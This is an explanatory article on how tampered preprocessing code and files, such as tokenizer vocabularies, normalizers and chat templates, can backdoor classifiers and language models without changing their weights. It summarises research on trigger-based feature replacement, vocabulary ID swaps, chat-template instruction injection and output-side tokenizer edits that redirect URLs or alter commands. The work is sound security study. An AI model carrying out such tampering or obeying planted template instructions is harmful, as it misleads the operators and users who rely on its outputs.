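# How compromised preprocessing libraries can make a classifier give wrong answers, and what prevents it

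## What is preprocessing, and what does it mean to attack it?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a spam filter that labels each email as spam or not spam. The model works only on numbers. Preprocessing is the code that turns the raw input, such as the bytes of an email or the pixels of a photograph, into those numbers, which are called features. It runs every time the trained model is used on new inputs, a process called inference.

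Developers take most of this code from libraries that other people maintain, and anyone who can change one of those libraries can change what the model receives. The classifier may then give a wrong answer even though nobody has changed the model. This is one kind of supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its victim through software or files the victim gets from others.

The idea of attacking preprocessing goes back at least to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which laid out the attack surface along a pipeline that runs from collecting inputs, through processing them, to the model and the action taken on its output. *Summoning Demons* (2017), which looked for exploitable bugs in machine-learning software, described feature extraction as "the backbone for the integrity of the system". Yet *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) argued that research still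 typically focuses on securing the model, while developers assume that the system deployed around it is safe.

### One message on its way to a label

Suppose a spam filter receives the message in the first row below. The first two letters of "ﬁrst" are really a single character, the typographic ligature ﬁ. The filter counts how often each of five words occurs: claim, first, meeting, now, prize. (A real vocabulary is far larger.)

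| Step | Result for this message | Usual origin of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | `<p>ﬁrst prize: claim your PRIZE now</p>` | Standard library, sometimes with an outside package that guesses the encoding |
| Unicode normalization | `<p>first prize: claim your PRIZE now</p>` | Standard library or tokenizer library |
| Removal of markup, lowercasing | `first prize: claim your prize now` | HTML-parsing library, text library |
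| Tokenization | first, prize, claim, your, prize, now | Text or tokenizer library |
| Features | claim 1, first 1, meeting 0, now 1, prize 2 | Text or machine-learning library |
| Model | a spam score | Trained weights, run by a machine-learning library |
| Label | spam | The developer's own code |

Decoding turns bytes into characters according to an encoding. The ligature is three bytes in the common encoding UTF-8, and a program that reads those bytes as Latin-1 gets three unrelated characters instead. *Feature extraction*, part of the user guide to the popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends two outside packages for troublesome text, chardet to guess the encoding and ftfy to repair some decoding errors. The guide also warns that chardet may get one of the guide's three sample texts wrong, depending on the installed version. So even without an attacker, the same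 bytes can produce different features after a library update.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several spellings of the same text. For example, "Ç" can be one character, or a C followed by a combining cedilla. Normalization picks one spelling, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four ways to do it. NFD splits composite characters into their parts, and NFC splits and then recombines them. NFKD and NFKC also replace characters such as the ligature in the toy message with plain equivalents. Under NFC the ligature would remain, so the word would match nothing in the vocabulary and the count for "first" would be 0. NFKC fixes that, but it also turns i⁹ into i9, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly. Plain ASCII text passes through all four forms unchanged, so a test set of ordinary English messages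 barely tests this step.

Next the program strips the HTML tags. In scikit-learn this step belongs in a "preprocessor", a function that takes the whole document as one string and returns another. Developers can supply their own. The tokenizer then splits the string into pieces and gives each distinct piece an integer. scikit-learn's default tokenizer keeps words of two or more letters and drops punctuation. It keeps "Your", but the toy vocabulary has no column for that word, so the count step ignores it, as scikit-learn does with any word that was absent from the training texts. The counts also lose word order, so "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical features.

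Language models use token IDs, integers that each stand for a piece of text, in place of counts. *Tokenizer*, documentation from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used tokenizer library, divides the conversion from text to IDs into four stages. A normalizer cleans the text, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into words, a tokenization model cuts the words into smaller pieces and looks up their IDs, and a post-processor adds special markers, for example at the start and end.

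Preprocessing differs from model to model. In Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the tokenizer of one BERT model turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Given "Hello, how are  you?" with a double space, BERT's tokenizer discards the extra space, GPT-2's keeps it as a separate piece, and T5's discards it but leaves the comma attached to "Hello". Each result is right for its own model, which learned from text split that way. Features are therefore correct for a model if they match what the preprocessing used in its training would have produced. Checking this requires a trustworthy copy of that preprocessing.

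### Why checking the model misses the preprocessing

The whole system fits in one line:

y = f(φ(x))

Here x is the raw input, f is the classifier and y is the label. The feature extractor φ (phi) is the whole chain of preprocessing steps. For the toy message, φ(x) is the list (1, 1, 0, 1, 2). An attacker who tampers with the preprocessing replaces φ with another function φ̃, so the system computes f(φ̃(x)).

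An operator can check whether a model's weights file has been altered by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the published value. This check covers only the model f, so its result is the same whether the system runs the original preprocessing φ or the compromised version φ̃.

Inspecting the model more closely does not help either. Even an auditor who knew the label f gives to every possible list of features could not tell which list a particular message produces, because that depends on φ alone. If φ̃ turns the toy message into (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), a single occurrence of "meeting", then f labels that list correctly, but the label is wrong for the message.

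Published attacks on neighbouring parts of the software stack have the same structure. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) tampers with the random number generator that an image-generating model relies on, leaving the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) inserts a backdoor through the compiler, the program that translates the model into machine code. It concludes that some backdoors can be found reliably only at the stage where they enter. To support this, it maps 24 points in the machine-learning pipeline where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The map includes the preprocessing of training and test data but has no separate entry for the preprocessing of live inputs.

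### The software around the model

A dependency is a library that a program needs. A transitive dependency is a library that another dependency needs. For example, if the spam filter uses a text-cleaning library and that library uses chardet, the filter depends on chardet, though the filter's developer may never have heard of it. These chains get long. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017) examined three frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and found that their code bases often had hundreds of thousands of lines and depended on many third-party packages, including ones for image and video processing. Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version, ideally together with its hash.

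Operators commonly ship the finished system as a container image, a packaged file system that holds an application and its dependencies. They may attach a signature, which is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a key or identity approved a particular file. Clifford and colleagues point out that a signature on a model shows only that the file came from someone with access to the key, so the recipient must still trust that person's whole supply chain. Provenance is a verifiable record of the source and build process that produced a file. An end-to-end test sends raw input through the entire deployed pipeline and checks the final answer, so it runs φ, which a test of f on stored features does not.

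### Triggers, backdoors and hidden channels

A library that spoiled every feature would soon attract complaints. A careful attacker uses a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which is some property of the input. In the preprocessing, a backdoor has a simple form:

- φ̃(x) = v\*, if x contains the trigger;
- φ̃(x) = φ(x), otherwise,

where v\* stands for features of the attacker's choosing. They may be a fixed list or a modified version of the true one.

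Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and by the second line of the formula, a preprocessing backdoor does not change it. Attackers who hide a backdoor in a model's weights usually cannot guarantee this, since the same weights process every input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its glossary of machine learning attacks that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious.

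Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define their attack in almost the same two lines in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. A chat template is a small program, distributed with a language model, that puts a conversation into the text format the model expects. Their altered template adds hidden instructions when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, and otherwise produces the same text as the original template. Since the template runs before the model, it is part of φ.

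For a classifier, a hidden channel is a way for an attacker to influence the answer through feature values that nobody inspects. The term resembles "covert channel", which in computer security usually means a concealed way to pass information out of a system, such as encoding a password in the timing of network traffic. A hidden channel instead carries the attacker's influence into the classifier's decision, and no secret needs to leave the system. Both differ from a side channel, which NIST defines as a way to infer a secret from effects such as execution time or power consumption.

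The channel stays hidden mainly because features are tedious to read. According to scikit-learn's guide, a collection of 10,000 short texts such as emails has a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, while a single text uses between 100 and 1,000 of them. A typical text's feature list is therefore more than 99% zeros. A variant called feature hashing computes each word's column directly from the word and keeps no record of the word. This saves memory "at the expense of inspectability", according to the guide.

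### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. In attacks on preprocessing, the attacker can change code or data files in φ but cannot change the weights of f, and may or may not control the input. We assume the developer trained the model with untampered preprocessing, so the tampering affects only inference.

Data files matter as much as code. A vocabulary file decides which column a word lands in, and a tokenizer's configuration can rewrite text by design. Hugging Face's *Components* lists a normalizer that replaces any chosen string with another, with the example of turning "banana" into "benene". Such files tend to get less protection than the model does. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) observe in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that weights and containers often carry signatures or hashes, while templates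 and configuration files remain easy to change. Their own attack exploits the same weak protection, but it is not an attack on φ because it alters the output after the model produces it.

The rule against changing weights is partly a simplification. In Python, importing anything from a package runs that package's initialization file, and *Targeted Manipulation* points out that a tampered one can modify any code in the project directory. Such code could probably also alter the weights in memory or overwrite the label. The rule is still worth keeping because it isolates the damage that remains possible when every check on the model passes. It also literally describes some attackers, such as the one in Fogel and colleagues' study, who has no access to the training data or the victim's servers and leaves the weights alone. This attacker only publishes a model file with an altered template and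 waits for someone to download it.

Which triggers are practical depends on how much control the attacker has over the input. A spammer who has also compromised the filter's text library can use an odd phrase as the trigger and put it in every message. An attacker who cannot send messages needs a trigger that will appear in them anyway, such as a competitor's name.

NIST calls the power to alter third-party libraries "source code control" and power over live inputs "testing data control". The same publication leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A compromised preprocessing library falls between traditional cybersecurity and AI security, because the break-in is ordinary software tampering and the damage is a wrong prediction. This may partly explain why it has been studied less than attacks on models.

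Three better-known attacks change something other than preprocessing. An adversarial-example attack changes only the input, even when it exploits a weakness in uncompromised preprocessing. *Fall of Giants* (2021) attacks commercial text-analysis services this way. Data poisoning changes the training data, so the model learns the wrong thing. A weight backdoor changes the model itself.

*Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2017) describes a weight backdoor that is easy to mistake for a preprocessing attack. It also splits the system into a feature extractor and a classifier, and it attacks the extractor without knowledge of the classifier. But the extractor is a neural network, and the attack changes 4.27% of its parameters by tiny amounts, so a hash of the extractor's weights file would reveal the change.

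## How can changed features alter the answer when the model is untouched?

A spam filter even smaller than the one above could count three words, multiply each count by a fixed weight and add the results to a constant called the bias. The bias is −1.0, and the weights are 1.5 for "free", 2.0 for "winner" and −1.8 for "meeting". A total above zero means spam.

A message that contains "free" and "winner" once each scores −1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s into a probability, here 0.92. (A model of this form is called a logistic regression.) Now suppose a compromised extractor drops "winner" and reports one "meeting" that the message does not contain. The score becomes −1.0 + 1.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, the probability falls to 0.21, and the message reaches the inbox. Neither change would have been enough alone:

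| Counts the model receives | Score | Spam probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 2.5 | 0.92 | spam |
| "winner" missing | 0.5 | 0.62 | spam |
| One false "meeting" | 0.7 | 0.67 | spam |
| Both changes | −1.3 | 0.21 | not spam |

A linear model's original score is s = w·φ(x) + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the bias. If the features change by δ = φ̃(x) − φ(x), the new score is s + w·δ. Ignoring exact ties, the label flips when w·δ has the opposite sign to s and is larger in size. The size of s is called the margin. In the example, w·δ = −2.0 − 1.8 = −3.8, which is larger in size than the margin of 2.5, so the label flips.

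The margin also depends on the threshold the operator sets. If the filter blocks only messages with a spam probability above 0.9, the cut-off is a score of about 2.2, and the same message exceeds it by only 0.3. Removing either "free" or "winner" would then let the message through.

In 2010, an accidental error in one yes-or-no feature made the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin more likely to flag legitimate mail, although the points it gave each rule and its threshold for spam had not changed. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and by default treats 5.0 points as spam, according to Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010). One rule was meant to catch dates far in the future, but it matched every year from 2010 to 2099, so when 2010 arrived, it matched most new mail. O'Shea (2010), in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, warned that the rule added up to 3.6 points, so a legitimate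 message could need only 1.4 points from other rules to count as spam.

### Borrowing the features of another input

To plan the change to "winner" and "meeting", an attacker would need some idea of the weights. There is a simpler method that needs none. Let r be some other input that already receives the label the attacker wants, y\*, so that f(φ(r)) = y\*. If the compromised extractor returns the features of r whenever it receives x, then

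f(φ̃(x)) = f(φ(r)) = y\*.

This holds for any deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same features the same label, whether it has three weights or billions. In the toy filter, r could be a message containing only the word "meeting", which scores −2.8 and has a spam probability of 0.06. The attacker only needs to know that r gets through the filter, which they can learn by sending it.

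The attacker does not need to control all of φ. A compromised decoding library could replace the text of x with the text of r, and the uncompromised steps after it would then compute φ(r), so the attacker would not need to know the vocabulary.

The argument fails if information about x reaches the decision by another route. If separate code adds 3.0 to the score when the sender is on a blocklist, the borrowed features still contribute −2.8, but the total is 0.2 and the message is classified as spam again. A human who reads the original message, or a rule that rejects certain attachments before classification, can also change the outcome. So can a classifier that also uses earlier messages from the same sender. Randomness inside the classifier offers less protection, because if f adds random noise to its features, x receives each label as often as r would.

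### Why a rare trigger barely moves accuracy

To stay unnoticed, an attacker would use the features of r only when the input x contains a trigger. This condition can be written as a yes-or-no function T(x), like the one in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). The features are unchanged, φ̃(x) = φ(x), unless T(x) is true.

Code can respond to a trigger only if it can read the input. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied hostile extensions to the software that executes models, and concluded that an extension that cannot read the data passing through it can attack only indiscriminately. Preprocessing code must read the input to do its job, but later steps receive less of it. For example, a tokenizer that receives text after the HTML tags have been removed cannot react to a hidden tag.

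How much can such an extractor change the system's overall accuracy? Draw a random input with its true label. Let A be the event that the original system labels it correctly, and B the event that the compromised system does. Without the trigger the two systems behave identically, so those inputs contribute equally to both accuracies and cancel out:

P(A) − P(B) = P(A and T) − P(B and T).

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and P(T), so they cannot differ by more than P(T):

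|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(T).

Cryptographers use this argument so often that Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, names it the Difference Lemma, though he calls it "completely trivial". If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a filter with 98% accuracy will still score between 97.99% and 98.01%. Updating the training data could easily change its accuracy by more than that.

The bound applies to whichever collection of inputs P describes, so the choice of P matters a great deal. A spammer who puts an odd phrase in every message may account for a fifth of live mail, while the developer's test set contains no such message. The measured accuracy then stays the same even though the filter is failing badly in use. Similarly, SpamAssassin's date rule matched hardly any mail in 2009 but most new mail once 2010 began. Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a small group. If the trigger is a competitor's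 name, the filter may block nearly all of that company's mail while overall accuracy barely changes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The classifier is accurate when the bank tests it on held-out applications, but the supplier can get any application approved by changing a few of its least significant digits. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier. The trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly query the original and altered classifiers to find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

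A feature extractor could use the same kind of trigger, but this guarantee holds only against testers who query the system without looking inside. Anyone who read the extractor's code would find a signature check that a text-cleaning library has no reason to contain.

### Four kinds of change

A hostile change can affect all inputs or only triggered ones, and it can be designed to produce a chosen label or just any error. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, similarly classifies attacks by whether they are meant to cause errors on particular inputs or on any input, and by whether the error must be a specific class or can be any wrong one. It also notes that researchers have used "targeted" for both distinctions.

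| Change | Example in the toy filter | What an operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, disruptive | Swap the counts of "winner" and "meeting" in every message | Accuracy falls, and users report errors of both kinds |
| Constant, aimed at a label | Add one "meeting" to every message | More spam gets through, and the share of mail labelled spam falls |
| Triggered, disruptive | Scramble the counts if an odd phrase appears | Accuracy moves by at most P(T), and the errors look like bad luck |
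| Triggered, aimed at a label | Return a harmless message's counts if an odd phrase appears | Accuracy moves by at most P(T), and the errors all favour the attacker |

Accidental preprocessing bugs show that changing every input in the same way can noticeably reduce a model's accuracy. *ML-EXray* (2021) ran Android apps on standard test images and introduced one preprocessing mistake at a time: the wrong resizing method, the wrong order of colour channels, the wrong number scale or a rotated image. Each mistake reduced the accuracy of unmodified models. *SysNoise* (2023) tested smaller differences. It found that popular image libraries decode the same file into different pixel values, and that accuracy dropped when the library used in deployment differed from the one used in training. This can make an attack harder to recognise, because an operator who sees a small drop in accuracy after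 an update could attribute it to ordinary differences between libraries.

Even an accidental preprocessing error can push every answer in the same direction. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models that measure fetal heads in ultrasound images. With the same images and trained models, squashing each image into the required shape gave an average error of 49.45 mm, while padding it to preserve its proportions gave 16.59 mm. Squashing led to an underestimate in every case, because a head compressed along one axis fits a smaller ellipse. These models output a length, but a classifier that flagged small heads would also have erred in one direction, by flagging too many.

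Applying the same change to every message to favor one label may alter only some of the answers. Adding one "meeting" to every message lowers every score by 1.8, so the only additional spam the filter lets through is spam with a margin below 1.8. It would still catch the message with "free" and "winner". An attacker can choose a smaller shift, which lets less spam through but is harder to distinguish from a gradual change in the mail itself.

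Noticing a problem is also only the first step. Grepular recorded that discussion of SpamAssassin's date rule began on the project's mailing list at 00:57 GMT on 1 January 2010, and O'Shea dates the corrected rules to about 19:00 that day. According to the SpamAssassin Bugzilla discussion *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010), the developers had written a fix five months earlier but never sent it to users. One administrator installed the new rules but still saw the extra points, then realized they had been restarting the wrong program.

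Triggered changes rarely produce such a wave of complaints. The altered features also do not have to look plausible if nobody sees them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes this point about libraries that create modified copies of training examples. Developers typically do not keep or review those copies, so an attacker who controls the library can change them in any way. The same is true of features that a live system computes, uses once and discards.

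### Feature extractors that are themselves models

The first detailed analyses of malicious feature extractors concerned neural networks. In their 2017 attack, Ji and colleagues required that the attacker succeed on the trigger, that the altered extractor look almost the same as the original when someone compares the files, and that the system behave almost the same as before on all other inputs.

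Researchers tested an attack that alters a feature extractor's parameters on a system that sorts skin images into three groups, one of them malignant. In each of 200 trials, they tried to make the system classify one particular malignant image as benign. They didn't know which classifier the system would use, so they trained a stand-in and used it to choose which parameters to alter. When they changed each parameter by at most 0.001, the attack succeeded about half the time if the developer then retrained the whole system, and about 45 percentage points more often if the developer retrained only the classifier. Raising the limit to 0.01 made the attack succeed every time, even after full retraining.

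In a companion study closer to the toy filter, *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) attacked a system that predicts diagnoses from hospital records. The system treats each record like a text, with 2,761 possible medical events in place of words. The extractor is a table that assigns 100 numbers to each event, and a patient's features are a weighted average of the entries for their events. The classifier is a logistic regression, so the flip condition applies directly. The attacker alters table entries until the shift in one patient's average outweighs that patient's margin.

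Under the strictest limit on the changes, the largest change to any number in the table averaged about 0.004, but the attack still succeeded for more than 70% of the chosen patients. It also changed the labels of about 0.6% of other patients. Anyone whose record includes an altered event gets slightly different features, which is enough to flip a label that had a very small margin.

In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adjusted the extractor so that the features of the trigger image moved towards those of a reference image from the desired class. This is in effect a learned version of feature replacement. At the best settings, it worked on 98% of the chosen skin images, 96% of speech recordings and 97% of faces. The attack did not require knowledge of the classifier, but its success rate on skin images ranged from 80% to 99% across three alternative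 classifier designs. Ji and colleagues suggest that the attack works across classifiers because those used with large extractors tend to be simple, so a shift in the features produces a roughly proportional shift in the output.

A second route to the decision may limit the damage from a malicious extractor without preventing it. The same study included a steering system with three cameras, each with its own extractor. One malicious extractor raised the squared error in the steering angle to 0.22 on the chosen scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the uncompromised system. When all three extractors were malicious and coordinated, the error reached 0.67.

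Altered code gives an attacker several advantages over these altered networks. It can return the reference features exactly, and extra triggers need not affect any other input. In a network, extra triggers reduce accuracy on other inputs. When Ji and colleagues packed ten chosen skin images into one extractor, the chance of fooling the system on all ten was 90%, and its accuracy on other skin images fell by 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for a single image. In code, one rule, such as checking for a phrase, can cover any number of inputs. Retraining the classifier does not remove that rule, though some learned backdoors also survive retraining, as *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) shows for models that control robots.

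The altered network's main advantage to an attacker is that it is hard to inspect. According to the 2018 study, a neural network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that a tool for tracing the influence of particular data may mark everything as affected. By contrast, a hostile rule in a library is usually a separate piece of logic that a reviewer can read, provided they review the version that actually runs.

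## What can altered text processing do to a classifier?

An attacker can also change a text classifier's features by editing a data file, without adding hostile code. The most important such file is the tokenizer's vocabulary, which maps strings to token IDs and usually has tens of thousands of entries. For models on Hugging Face's public hub, the vocabulary is often stored in tokenizer.json, which the software loads along with the model. Changing one token ID in that file can make the model treat one word as another.

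### Why the weights depend on the vocabulary

The first layer of a language model is an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token ID. When the model receives ID 3499, it looks up row 3499 and does all further calculation with those numbers. The numbers are set during training, so if "allow" had ID 3499 throughout training, row 3499 holds what the model learned about "allow". The row does not contain the word's spelling, so only the vocabulary file connects it to the word.

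Write V(s) for the ID that the vocabulary gives to a string s, and E[i] for row i of the embedding table. The model then works with E[V(s)]. If an altered vocabulary Ṽ gives "deny" the ID of "allow",

E[Ṽ(deny)] = E[V(allow)],

although E, which belongs to the weights, is exactly as it was.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* works through this edit for bert-base-uncased, a common English model. IDs 101 and 102 mark the start and end of the text, and each word here has one ID:

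| Vocabulary | IDs for "deny all unauthorized users" |
|---|---|
| Original | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| "deny" changed from 9772 to 3499 | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |

The second row is also what the original tokenizer produces for "allow all unauthorized users", so changing a single word has given one input the features of another. Any classifier that sorts access rules into strict and permissive would have to give both sentences the same label, because it receives the same input for both. NVIDIA's post reports no experiment with a classifier, but this conclusion follows without one.

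The edit is visible in the file because two strings now share ID 3499 and no string has ID 9772. A sound vocabulary gives each string its own ID, but NVIDIA points out that common loading code does not enforce this.

An attacker could also alter what a model does by changing how text is split into tokens, without giving any word a false meaning. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, so a model sees only one of the many possible splits during training. According to *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), the model's behaviour on the other splits depends on whatever happened to carry over from training, and changing the split alone can get past a model's usual safety training.

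### Backdoors in the vocabulary

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) say in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* that they were the first to build a language-model backdoor without any training. Their attacker downloads a public model, alters its tokenizer and publishes the result. The attacker can read the model's weights but not its training data.

The simpler of their two methods, substitution, swaps the IDs of a trigger word and another word. To make the classifier treat "good" and "great" as negative, the attacker averages their embeddings, finds an antonym, and collects the antonym's nearest neighbours in the embedding table. A matching algorithm then pairs triggers with replacements to maximise the total distance between paired words. This avoids useless swaps, such as exchanging "good" for another word of praise.

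Insertion keeps the trigger word and adds another word beside it. For example, BERT's vocabulary has a single entry for "obama". The altered vocabulary makes the tokenizer split the name into two invented pieces, one with the ID of "good" and the other with the ID of "obama", so the model receives "good obama". Insertion does not work on strings such as "U.S.", which the tokenizer already splits into single characters.

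Huang and colleagues tested both methods on sentiment classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each of which uses a different tokenization algorithm. One dataset, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews. With the other, SemEval 2014, the task is to classify the sentiment towards one aspect of the thing reviewed, such as the food. The last column below gives the loss in AUC on clean data. AUC is roughly the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

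| Method | Success on SST-2 | Success on SemEval 2014 | Average loss in clean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 78–84% | 81–87% | 0.7 points |
| Insertion | 75–97% | 70–86% | 2.6 points |

The SST-2 test probably used only 32 triggered sentences, because every success rate for that dataset is a multiple of 1/32. Substitution would then have worked on 25, 26 and 27 of them for the three models, and these differences are too small to show which model is more vulnerable. The best insertion result would be 31 out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 99%. The SemEval rates fit larger sets of 297 sentences for substitution and 199 for insertion. The tables also don't show how often the models misclassified the same sentences with the original tokenizer, and they would have got some of them wrong anyway.

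Accuracy on clean text falls because changing a few words can also affect text without the trigger. If an attacker swaps the IDs of "good" and a negative word, reviews containing the negative word change as well. With insertion, the invented pieces can appear inside unrelated words. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason accuracy fell further, by up to 4.5 points, when they inserted three words. In the bound from the previous section, the event T is therefore the appearance of any string processed differently under the new file, which can be much more common than the intended trigger. In a separate test on machine translation, the researchers removed sentences containing the trigger from the clean set, and the scores did not change.

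Names were easier to attack than sentiment. In named entity recognition, a model labels the words in a text that refer to people, organizations or places. Substitution made three such models miss "USDA", "Reuters" and "World Cup" every time, while F1, the usual accuracy measure, fell by less than 0.25 points on clean data. The perfect success rate is unsurprising because the name is absent from the text the model receives. The attacker also needed the model only to miss the name, not to give it a particular wrong label. Insertion, which leaves the name in place, succeeded 80% to 92% of the time.

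The sentiment attack has high success rates, but its triggers are common words, which makes it easier to notice. The researchers chose "good" and "great" from the most frequent adjectives in the test data, and "food", "service" and "menu" because they were the most common aspects. A developer who typed "a good film" into the finished system would have a fair chance of discovering the fault. Ordinary testing would be much less likely to reveal a trigger such as the name of a company or politician, and the results on entities suggest that such a trigger would work at least as well.

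A vocabulary entry also gives an attacker less control than code does. It applies to its string in every text, so the attacker cannot delay its effect until a certain date or exempt a certain sender.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

Many developers now classify text by asking a general chat model for a label. That adds another file to the preprocessing, the chat template that Fogel and colleagues attacked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, tested an altered template on five classification datasets, including one of spam text messages. Their template adds a sentence to the model's standing instructions, telling it to give a chosen label to any text that contains the trigger. In the tests below the trigger was the meaningless word "cf" at the start of the message:

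| Model | Clean accuracy, original template | Clean accuracy, altered template | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 60.0% | 69.0% | 96.3% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 82.5% | 90.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral Small | 77.3% | 51.8% | 99.8% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 57.0% | 56.5% | 64.8% |

Half of the triggered messages already had the label the attacker wanted, so a model that was unaffected by the trigger and classified every message correctly would score 50% in the last column. Phi's 64.8% is therefore a weak result. Mistral scored 99.8%, but its clean accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level on this evenly split set and makes the attack less useful. This would happen if the model gave the attacker's label to nearly every message, with or without the trigger.

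These side effects occur because Wang and colleagues add their instruction to every request and rely on the model to check for the trigger, whereas Fogel and colleagues' template does the check itself. Wang and colleagues' method therefore changes clean inputs too, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to move by at most P(T). For two models, the added instruction raised clean accuracy by 8 and 9 points.

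Success with "cf" varied more between models when there were more labels. Across the six models, it ranged from 34% to 94% on a dataset with 14 classes, where chance is 7%, and from 17% to 79% on one with six classes, where chance is 17%. Wang and colleagues could not change the tokenizers of the three commercial models they tested, so they imitated the attack by adding the instruction to the models' standing instructions. This succeeded at least 91% of the time on every dataset. They attribute this to the commercial models' greater skill at following instructions. If they are right, better models are easier to attack in this way.

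### Changes on the way out

A tokenizer also uses its vocabulary to turn the token IDs a language model produces back into strings. An attacker can change the string that the user or the next program receives without changing the model's prediction.

In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated three attacks on the model Phi-4, each of which changed a single vocabulary entry. One edit sent every web address the model wrote through another server. Another turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deleted a file of secrets. A third added an extra command to every request the model made to an outside tool. The attack works with SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF, three common formats for distributing models.

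None of these demonstrations involved a classifier. Divyanshu lists classification labels among the strings an attacker could replace, but this is possible only if the system generates its label as text. BERT-style classifiers, such as those in the sentiment tests, compute a score for each class and never turn token IDs back into text, so changing that conversion cannot affect them. If a chat model answers with the word "spam", however, an altered vocabulary could print "safe" instead. The features and the model's decision would still be correct, because the change happens afterwards. Like the attack by Arif and colleagues, this does not tamper with φ.

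An edit meant to change the output can also disturb the input, since one table usually serves both. If an attacker replaces the string "spam" in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can no longer find that entry when the word appears in an incoming message, and has to build the word from smaller pieces.

*When Tokenizers Drift*, a 2025 study by Verma and Zhang for the security company Trend Micro, examined altered input processing in models that generate text rather than classify it. Verma and Zhang changed the rules the tokenizer uses to merge characters into longer pieces. In five small models, the number of tokens per character roughly doubled, from 0.32 to between 0.64 and 0.73. For GPT-2, this reduced the amount of English that fits in a 4,000-token window from about 12,500 characters to about 5,900.

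They measured cost and speed, not labels, but labels could also change because many classifiers read only a fixed number of tokens and cut off the rest. If the token count doubles, a long email may lose its second half before classification, and a spammer could put the sales pitch there. If long inputs are frequent, this would be fairly easy to notice because processing time and bills would both rise.

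In a second experiment, Verma and Zhang changed the normalizer rules in tokenizer.json, again leaving the model's weights unchanged. The new rules rewrote a customer's innocent reply to a support chatbot. The next program in the chain then treated the model's answer as a command, which led to the download of a harmless test file. The experiment shows what a rewritten input can lead to in a badly designed system that carries out whatever looks like a command. It does not measure how often a classifier would fail.

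### Stop words, merged characters and wrong languages

Other text steps offer similar openings. The three attacks below are illustrations. The studies cited with them examined ordinary processing, with no attacker involved.

**A stop-word list can drop "not".** Stop words are common words, such as "the" and "of", that some programs delete before counting the rest. Suppose a review classifier has a bias of zero, a weight of 1.2 for "good" and a weight of −2.0 for "not". "The food was not good" scores −0.8 and counts as negative. If someone adds "not" to the stop-word list after training, the review has the same features as "The food was good", so it scores 1.2 and counts as positive.

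Adding "not" to a stop word list would not look strange. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found that most already include "not". Some tokenizers split "wasn't" into "was" and "n't", and only one of the lists includes "n't". With such a tokenizer, most of these lists would remove the negation from "was not good" but not from "wasn't good".

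A stop-word list that drops "not" does less damage if the developer also used it in training, because the model then never learned to rely on the word. The danger is that the list changes between training and use, and there is no standard list to compare it against. Nothman and colleagues collected 2,066 distinct words from stop-word lists, and two thirds of those words appear in fewer than a tenth of the lists. The maintainers of scikit-learn did not know how their list had come about. A contributor had copied it from a research group in Glasgow. Someone removed the word "computer" in 2011, and the list had no attribution until 2012.

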